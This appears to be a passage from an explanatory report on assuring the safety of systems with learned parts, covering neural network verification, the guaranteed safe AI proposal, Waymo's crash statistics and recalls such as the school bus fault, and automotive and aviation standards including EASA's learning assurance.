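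Simulation can provide test hours more cheaply, and for some systems it can provide enough. Butler and Finelli's flight computer would take a million years to test because it receives ten inputs a second. If a system received one input a day and testers could simulate each in a tenth of a second, the same target would take about 1.3 years. This method could suit an emergency shutdown system that rarely has to act. It is less suited to a driving controller, which makes decisions continually, each depending on the ones before.

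By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini agreed that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They said the remaining doubt was about the equipment that runs the tests and the program that decides whether each answer is right. The reality gap also remains, however long the simulator runs.

Testers can also concentrate on dangerous situations. Suppose a pedestrian steps out without warning once in 100,000 miles, and the carmaker wants these encounters to cause no more than one death per billion miles. The car may then cause a death in at most one encounter in 10,000. By the rule of three, 30,000 staged encounters without a death would show this, whereas it would take 3 billion miles of ordinary driving to meet that many pedestrians stepping out. The testers need to know how often the encounter happens, make the staged version as difficult as the real one, and repeat the test for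 every dangerous situation they can list.

Strigini, to whom Jones was replying, agrees that the RAND calculation is incomplete, because everyone who builds a car takes precautions that justify some confidence in it before it drives a mile. He and his colleagues have calculated how much safe driving adds to that confidence, and have begun to allow for changes in the car or its use. They still find strong claims hard to prove, and their results depend heavily on how confident people were at the start.

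### Proofs about neural networks

A proof can cover every input in a stated range, including those nobody would test. For example, a network might have one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons that output max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The network adds the two outputs, and an engineer wants to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5.

Each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so a quick calculation shows only that the sum is at most 2. The verification program then splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, the second neuron outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron outputs 0 and the sum is again at most 1. The two cases cover every x, which proves that the sum is never more than 1.

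Researchers have used this approach most often on ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They trained 45 small networks to replace a very large table of advice. Each network receives five numbers: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

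One requirement is, in effect, that "clear of conflict" must not get the lowest score if the other aircraft is close, almost straight ahead and flying towards this one. Testing every combination of 100 values for each input would take 10 billion tests and still leave gaps between the tested values. If a verification program finishes, it either proves the requirement for the whole range of inputs or finds an input that violates it.

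Each network has 300 neurons, and each neuron can be on or off, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. The programs avoid checking nearly all of them by showing that most neurons can't switch within the range, or that a whole group of cases is safe. When Guy Katz and colleagues first checked the networks in 2017, they proved some requirements, found violations of others, and ran out of time on a few. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition still includes the 186 ACAS Xu problems, now with a limit of about two minutes each.

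Each ACAS Xu network has only about 13,000 adjustable numbers. The largest network in the 2026 competition, a picture classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million. In its 18 problems, programs must determine whether small changes to anything from one pixel to the whole picture can alter its answer, but a network's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that any program solved its problems. The competition's vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 adjustable numbers because their makers shrank them to make verification possible. The Llama model that lost a quarter of its layers has 8 billion adjustable numbers.

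The competition also shows how much researchers can prove about networks trained to be easy to verify. One network classifies small colour photographs into ten categories and gets 84 per cent right. For 66 per cent of the photographs, a program could prove that the answer stays right if no brightness value changes by more than 2 steps out of 255. A network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps got 57 per cent right, and researchers could prove only 35 per cent of its answers safe.

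These proofs cover tiny changes to particular photographs. Fog, or a pedestrian carrying a mattress, alters a picture by far more than 8 steps. For ACAS Xu, an engineer can write "an aircraft straight ahead" as a range of five numbers, but nobody knows how to write "a pedestrian" as a range of pixel values. Even the ACAS Xu requirements cover one piece of advice at a time. To prove that two aircraft will not collide, engineers would also need to describe how the aircraft move and whether each follows the advice.

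The verification programs can be wrong too. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and some of its problems contain hidden violations to catch programs that wrongly report that a property holds. Many programs also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers, which can change the answer in very close cases. The second-place program, vibecheck, was written over two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, which is itself a learned system.

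### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes extending proof from single networks to whole AI systems and their surroundings, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. Where people are unsure of that behavior, the model can include probabilities, and the verifier proves a limit on the chance of harm.

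This would let engineers find the system's internal design by search. They would have to specify what the whole system is allowed to do, much as the antenna's engineers did, and also how its surroundings respond. Scientists know many of the relevant equations for a drug-making machine or a power grid. For an AI system that talks to people, the model of its surroundings would have to include how people react to what they read.

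The obvious objection is that the world model is itself a specification, and it can be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about proofs of ordinary software in 1993: a proof applies to a description of the product and its environment, and the product has to work in the real one. They suggest a cautious way to account for this, which is to assume that the system fails whenever the description is wrong. Then

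P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the model is right) + P(model is wrong)

If the verifier proves that the chance of harm is below one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model omits something important, the chance of harm is only guaranteed to be below about one in 1,000. This is pessimistic, because a mistake in the model needn't lead to harm. But improving the figure would require a better model, since a stronger proof would not change it.

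Supporters can reply that every safety argument depends on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least lets other people check those assumptions for mistakes. The fleet with the clean record relied on an assumption about snow that nobody had written down. Engineers can also compare a model's predictions with what happens, and use a monitor that switches control to a backup when the two differ.

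Two of the competition's problems show how hard the model can be to write. In one, a small network stands in for the physics of a drone. In the other, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera. Its makers had no equations for what the camera would see, so they trained a second network to draw the view from the aircraft's position and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Any proof about the aircraft covers only the views that the second network can draw, so the engineers still have to find out how often the real camera sees something else. If they checked 3,000 independent photographs of the taxiway and found that the network could draw all of them, then by the rule of three, up to one view in 1,000 could still fall outside the proof.

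## How cars and aircraft with learned parts are approved

Regulators have let robotaxis carry passengers even though nobody can verify their neural networks as a whole. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard sets how well driving software must drive, so NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, mostly steps in after something has gone wrong. Some states, including California, also require permits. Aircraft makers must convince the authorities that an aircraft is safe before it carries paying passengers. The two industries have therefore collected different evidence about learned parts.

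### Two ways to build a driving system

Many driving systems have three parts. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will go, and planning chooses the car's path. All three can contain neural networks.

Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb ahead of a car. The perception network outputs a person 30 metres away who isn't moving. The prediction network gives a 10 per cent chance that she will step out in the next two seconds. The planning network slows the car, because even a small chance of hitting her outweighs a short delay. The engineers haven't specified how any of these networks works internally, but they can specify what each must pass to the next. They might require the perception network to find pedestrians within 40 metres in 99 per cent of pictures, and test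 this on recorded drives without using a car.

This requirement is weaker than the one for a brake hose. The car's planning software can cope if the network misses a pedestrian in one picture, but not in 50 in a row. Two networks could both score 99 per cent even if one's misses are scattered and the other misses every picture of the one pedestrian in a hundred who is carrying a mattress.

In an end-to-end system, one trained network takes in camera pictures and produces a path or the commands for steering and braking. Engineers can train it to imitate people. If p_t is the position the network chooses for the car at moment t, and h_t is where a human driver's car was, the score to minimise is

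Σ_t |p_t − h_t|²

Pedestrians don't appear in this formula, so the network has to learn that they matter from the way people drive around them. It can also use clues that a list of objects would leave out, such as a pedestrian looking at her phone. But the formula gives the same penalty for steering half a metre too far towards an empty lane as towards a cyclist, so companies usually add other objectives.

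Engineers also lose the list of objects, so if the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, they can't look up whether it failed to detect her or wrongly predicted what she would do. They can train the network to produce a list as an extra output, but the car's planned path doesn't have to depend on that list.

Tesla announced in its 2024 release notes for version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) that a single end-to-end network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code for city streets. Wayve, a British company, also calls its system end-to-end. Mobileye, which supplies many carmakers, argues for a "compound AI system" made of separate parts that can check one another. In late 2025 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, described a system that combines the two approaches. Waymo trains its model as a whole, so training can use errors in the path to correct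 perception too. The model still produces objects and road features in readable form, and a separate layer checks each path before the car follows it.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo says that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (a 95 per cent reduction) and 357 fewer in which an airbag went off (82 per cent) than it estimates average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

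If 55 is 95 per cent of the human total, that total is about 58, which leaves about 3 crashes for Waymo. Because this count is small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its long-run average is wide, from 0.6 to 8.8.

| Crashes over 271 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction, with 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% (85 to 99%) |
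| Airbag went off | 435 | 78 | 82% (78 to 86%) |

These ranges account only for chance in Waymo's crash count, not for error in the human crash rate, which is harder to judge. Waymo uses human crash rates for surface streets. People don't report every minor crash, so comparisons of serious crashes are more reliable. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and cars that are typically older than Waymo's, so a fleet could have a lower crash rate than that average without being safer than a sober driver in a new car.

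The way Waymo counts crashes probably makes its safety record look worse. In an update covering 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) says it counts every crash regardless of fault, so a robotaxi hit from behind at a red light adds to the total.

Waymo's staff also wrote the peer-reviewed study of its first 56.7 million miles. The study's main results, as reported in eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025), were 85 per cent fewer serious injuries, 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes and 96 per cent fewer crashes at intersections. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, counted liability insurance claims instead. *Waymo's safety record marks a turning point for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries over 25 million miles. Liability claims depend on who was to blame, so they are a useful check on crash counts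 that ignore blame. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that analyses by two news outlets also support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers.

There is much less evidence about deaths. Waymo's mileage has almost reached the 275 million miles that RAND calculated a fleet with no deaths would need, but Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit several vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo car. Leaving out such crashes would mean judging fault in every human crash in the comparison as well. The five areas also have little snow.

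Nobody can make the same comparison for Tesla's FSD from public data. Most Teslas that use it have a driver who is supposed to intervene, so a crash rate would describe the driver and the software together. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in which one of Tesla's systems was reportedly on. They found them in federal records, which the government publishes with parts blacked out. A crash count doesn't give a rate without the miles driven, and a system can be on during a crash without having caused it.

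### Investigations and recalls

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into reports of Teslas running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road with FSD on. The investigation covers 2.9 million vehicles, according to *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026), and NHTSA had 62 complaints by December. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to take over. Many of the drivers who crashed said the car gave them no warning.

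Tesla's Cybercab has no brake pedal, steering wheel or mirrors. On 3 September 2026, the day Tesla began commercial service with the car in Austin, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how the company had certified that the car meets all applicable federal standards. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will consider how far the certification relied on Tesla's judgment that some standards don't apply. The braking rule described at the start, for example, limits the force on a pedal. In October NHTSA also began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools. NHTSA's summary of the petition, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), lists four reports and no crashes.

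Waymo has had more recalls. A recall of driving software rarely involves a garage, because the company can send every car an update.

| Waymo recall | Fault | First response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | New software |
| May 2026 | Slowing for flooded roads without stopping | Tighter limits on driving in bad weather, and changed maps |
| June 2026 | Entering closed construction zones on freeways | No freeway driving |
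| November 2026 | Driving on in closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving |
| November 2026 | Poor response to police directing traffic | New software |

The flood recall followed an incident involving one empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that Waymo added new restrictions the same day and then recalled all 3,791 vehicles. Regulators estimated that 100 per cent of them had the defect, as expected for cars that run the same software.

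The freeway fault recurred after the June recall. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) counts at least 13 incidents in Phoenix and San Francisco before that recall. By November Waymo's cars were on freeways again, and California barred the cars from them after more had entered construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). The recall over police directions followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

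Federal investigators are also examining a January 2026 crash in Santa Monica, in which a Waymo vehicle hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car. Waymo says that its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. That comparison depends on a model of how quickly a person would have reacted, so the investigators have to judge the model as well as the car.

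### The school bus fault

American drivers must stop for a school bus and wait while its red lights are flashing and its stop sign is extended. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around one. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin then reported 19 cases since the start of the school year, including one in which a student was still in the road. NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were driving 2 million miles a week and thought there had very likely been other cases.

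According to recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a conflict between stopping for school buses and not obstructing priority vehicles, which include school buses. A car would stop for the bus, then move off because its software determined that it might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.

As in Leveson's chemical reactor case, a sensible instruction conflicted with a rule that should have taken priority. Waymo added that the sensors its cars use to avoid people kept working while the cars passed the buses. No collisions occurred, so a monitor that checked only for collisions would not have intervened.

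Waymo's description of the fault suggests that its system records decisions such as "yielding to a bus". If a network turned images directly into steering commands, engineers would have to infer the reason for a fault from the network's weights or from many experiments.

The recall covered software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to the release of 5 November. The fault may have arrived with an update, in which case Waymo's checks on that update missed it. The company finished installing a repair on 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), its chief safety officer said he believed the cars were now better than human drivers at this. In its explanation, Waymo described the cause in some detail but did not say whether engineers rewrote a rule or retrained a network, or how they looked for new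 faults.

A thorough check would run the new software on the recorded encounters, then on variations of them, such as a bus facing the other way or a stop sign only half extended. The engineers would also have to repeat the older tests for emergency vehicles, because a car that never moves while a bus is flashing its lights could block an ambulance.

The repair didn't end the violations. Austin's schools listed at least five after Waymo had told them about a software fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, began an investigation in 2026, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA began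 investigating the repair because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the repair was complete. dpa-AFX's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) gives the number of cars as 2,895.

*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Waymo said it had received no citations since March. In 2025 it had received 12 in under two months. At that pace, it would have received at least 24 more in the roughly four months of school between March and November. If the true average for those months were above three, the chance of receiving none would be less than 5 per cent, so the citation rate has probably fallen to an eighth or less of its 2025 level. But a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer catches it, and Waymo's later software changes may explain more of the drop than the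 original repair does.

### What the car standards ask for

Three standards deal with driving systems whose behaviour nobody can write down completely. US federal law doesn't require carmakers to follow any of them.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. It lists two main causes: an incomplete specification, and a sensor or program that isn't good enough for the situation. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They look for the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, change the design or restrict its use, and test the known cases again. They also use extensive driving and simulation to look for unknown hazardous situations. The school bus fault was an unknown hazard until September 2025. It was triggered when the car stopped for long enough that its software classified the car as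 an obstruction.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies similar thinking to AI. Since nobody can write out how a network should recognise a pedestrian, engineers specify the range of inputs, the performance to measure, and the data. They treat a data set much like a part, with its own requirements and checks for gaps. They must also argue that the remaining errors are acceptable, and monitor the system after release. A PAS is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

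Under UL 4600, a company writes a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles. It lists subjects the safety case must cover, and an independent assessor reviews the case. The company must also choose measurements that would reveal a false claim. For the claim "our cars wait for school buses", it could count how often a car moves while a bus has its stop sign out. Such a count might have helped Waymo find the fault before a television station did.

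### One line of code, one requirement

Aircraft software follows DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011. Engineers start from what the aircraft system must do, derive requirements for the software, and refine them until a programmer can write code from them. A reviewer can then trace each line of code back to the requirement it serves.

A simplified requirement might be to sound a warning if an aircraft is below 1,000 feet with its wheels up and its speed below 150 knots. The programmer writes one line that checks the three conditions. For the most critical software, testers must show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes four tests. In the first test, all three conditions are true and the warning sounds. In each of the other three, a different condition is false and the warning does not sound.

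Testers write tests from the requirements, and a tool records which code runs during testing. If some code never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code serves no purpose and engineers must remove it. They may keep code meant for another version of the aircraft, but they must show that it can't run by accident.

A neural network easily meets these rules without satisfying their purpose. The program that runs it can be a few dozen lines that multiply inputs by weights, add up the results and replace negative totals with zero. Every line serves the requirement to run the network, and one test picture that activates some neurons but not others will run every line and both outcomes of the check for negative totals. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights. Even the small ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have about 13,000 adjustable numbers each, and nobody can say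 which requirement a particular number serves. Engineers also can't safely remove weights that seem purposeless, since in one language model a handful of weights among a billion turned out to be vital.

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, began by setting out how and why existing standards can't be relied on for AI, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), told Asian and Pacific regulators that a learned system's behaviour may be difficult to describe fully by passing requirements down from the whole system to its parts.

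### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's approach to learned parts is learning assurance, which it developed in a 2024 concept paper. EASA keeps the usual requirements for the system around a learned part but changes the methods used for the part itself. Learning assurance is meant to show that engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the part meets its requirements and also works on new data and under disturbance.

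One of the paper's worked examples is a visual landing system developed with the Swiss company Daedalean. For an invented network that finds the runway in camera pictures, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. Write requirements for the network as a whole, such as how accurately it must locate the runway. Others cover its interfaces, its security and how it recognises pictures unlike those it learned from.
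2. Define its operating conditions. These start from the aircraft's own, such as weather and distance from the runway. Engineers add whatever matters to a network, including brightness, contrast and blur from a vibrating camera. The range for one condition can depend on another, so the maximum distance might be shorter in haze.
3. Specify the data. Engineers must be able to trace every picture to its origin, and the pictures must represent the operating conditions.
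4. Collect, label and clean the pictures, checking after each change that they still meet the requirements. Artificial pictures can fill gaps. Divide the pictures into three separate sets.
5. Train the network on the first set and use the second to choose between versions.
6. Test the chosen version on the third set, which has played no part so far. Check unusual cases and small disturbances too.
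7. Move the network to the aircraft's computer, which may store each weight with fewer digits, and check it again.
8. In service, watch for conditions outside the stated range and for gradual changes in the surroundings.

Choices made during development can create new requirements. If engineers shrink the images to save computing time, a distant runway may no longer be visible in them, so the network can be used only closer to the runway. EASA wants engineers to report such limits to the people who assess the safety of the whole aircraft.

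The third step is the hardest to finish. With ten operating conditions, each divided into five ranges, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly 10 million. A hundred pictures of each would total almost a billion. Engineers therefore have to argue that some combinations matter less or can't occur. EASA asks experts to review the list of conditions for completeness, but they may miss one as unlikely as Layzell's soldering iron. EASA warns that current technology may not be good enough to meet some of its objectives.

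### Aviation rules in late 2026

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI on 10 November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. They set general standards for systems that assist people or work alongside them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation. In *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, Bailey (2025) expected it in 2026.

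Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as setting two initial limits in its first proposal. EASA restricts how critical a learned system's job may be, and it does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. The second limit makes testing more informative because the weights used in flight are the ones engineers tested. Meanwhile, EASA (2026) has extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate without a person present.

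The SAE and EUROCAE committee has been working since 2019 on a standard for developing learned parts for aircraft (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE). The draft went out for public comment in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) hoped to publish the standard by June 2026. It was still a draft in late October 2026, when EUROCAE's *WG-114* gave a target of 31 December. The committee's work on reinforcement learning should follow in mid-2027.

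EASA describes learned systems that assist flight crews as something the industry is exploring. The closest approved relative is probably ACAS Xa, a system that warns pilots of a collision and tells them to climb or descend. It is a searched design but doesn't learn from examples. Engineers modelled how two aircraft might move and set a cost for collisions, unnecessary alarms and changes of advice. A computer then found the advice with the lowest expected cost in every situation by solving

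J(s) = min_a [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ]

where s is the situation, a the advice, c the immediate cost, and P the probability that situation s′ comes next. The result is a table with millions of entries that nobody wrote. RTCA and EUROCAE published the standard for it in 2018, after researchers had simulated very large numbers of encounters. The table never changes in flight, ordinary software reads it, and the advice is only about climbing and descending. The learned ACAS Xu networks remain experimental.

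### What replaces the component specification

In aviation, the learned part as a whole still has a specification. EASA would have engineers state what the runway network must do and test it before it goes into an aircraft, as NASA did with the evolved antenna. Engineers would specify the data and operating conditions instead of writing requirements for the smaller parts inside the network. How well this works in service is unknown, because there are no flight records for such systems to compare with Waymo's 271 million miles.

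American regulators of robotaxis rely mainly on measured outcomes, and both regulators and companies reduce risk by restricting the conditions in which the cars drive. California could bar Waymo from freeways without knowing anything about its neural networks. Waymo likewise responded to floods and construction zones by limiting where and when its cars drove until the software improved. Such limits are quick to impose and anyone can check them, but they reduce service and work only for hazards confined to particular places or times.

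Measuring outcomes alone would not have revealed the school bus fault. Nobody was hurt, so the fault did not appear in the crash figures, and Waymo's record remained excellent while its cars drove past children getting off buses. People noticed because the law specifies exactly what a driver must do, and anyone with a camera could check whether the cars obeyed it. Better data might not have helped either, because by Waymo's account the cars recognised the buses and stopped for them but misjudged how long to wait.
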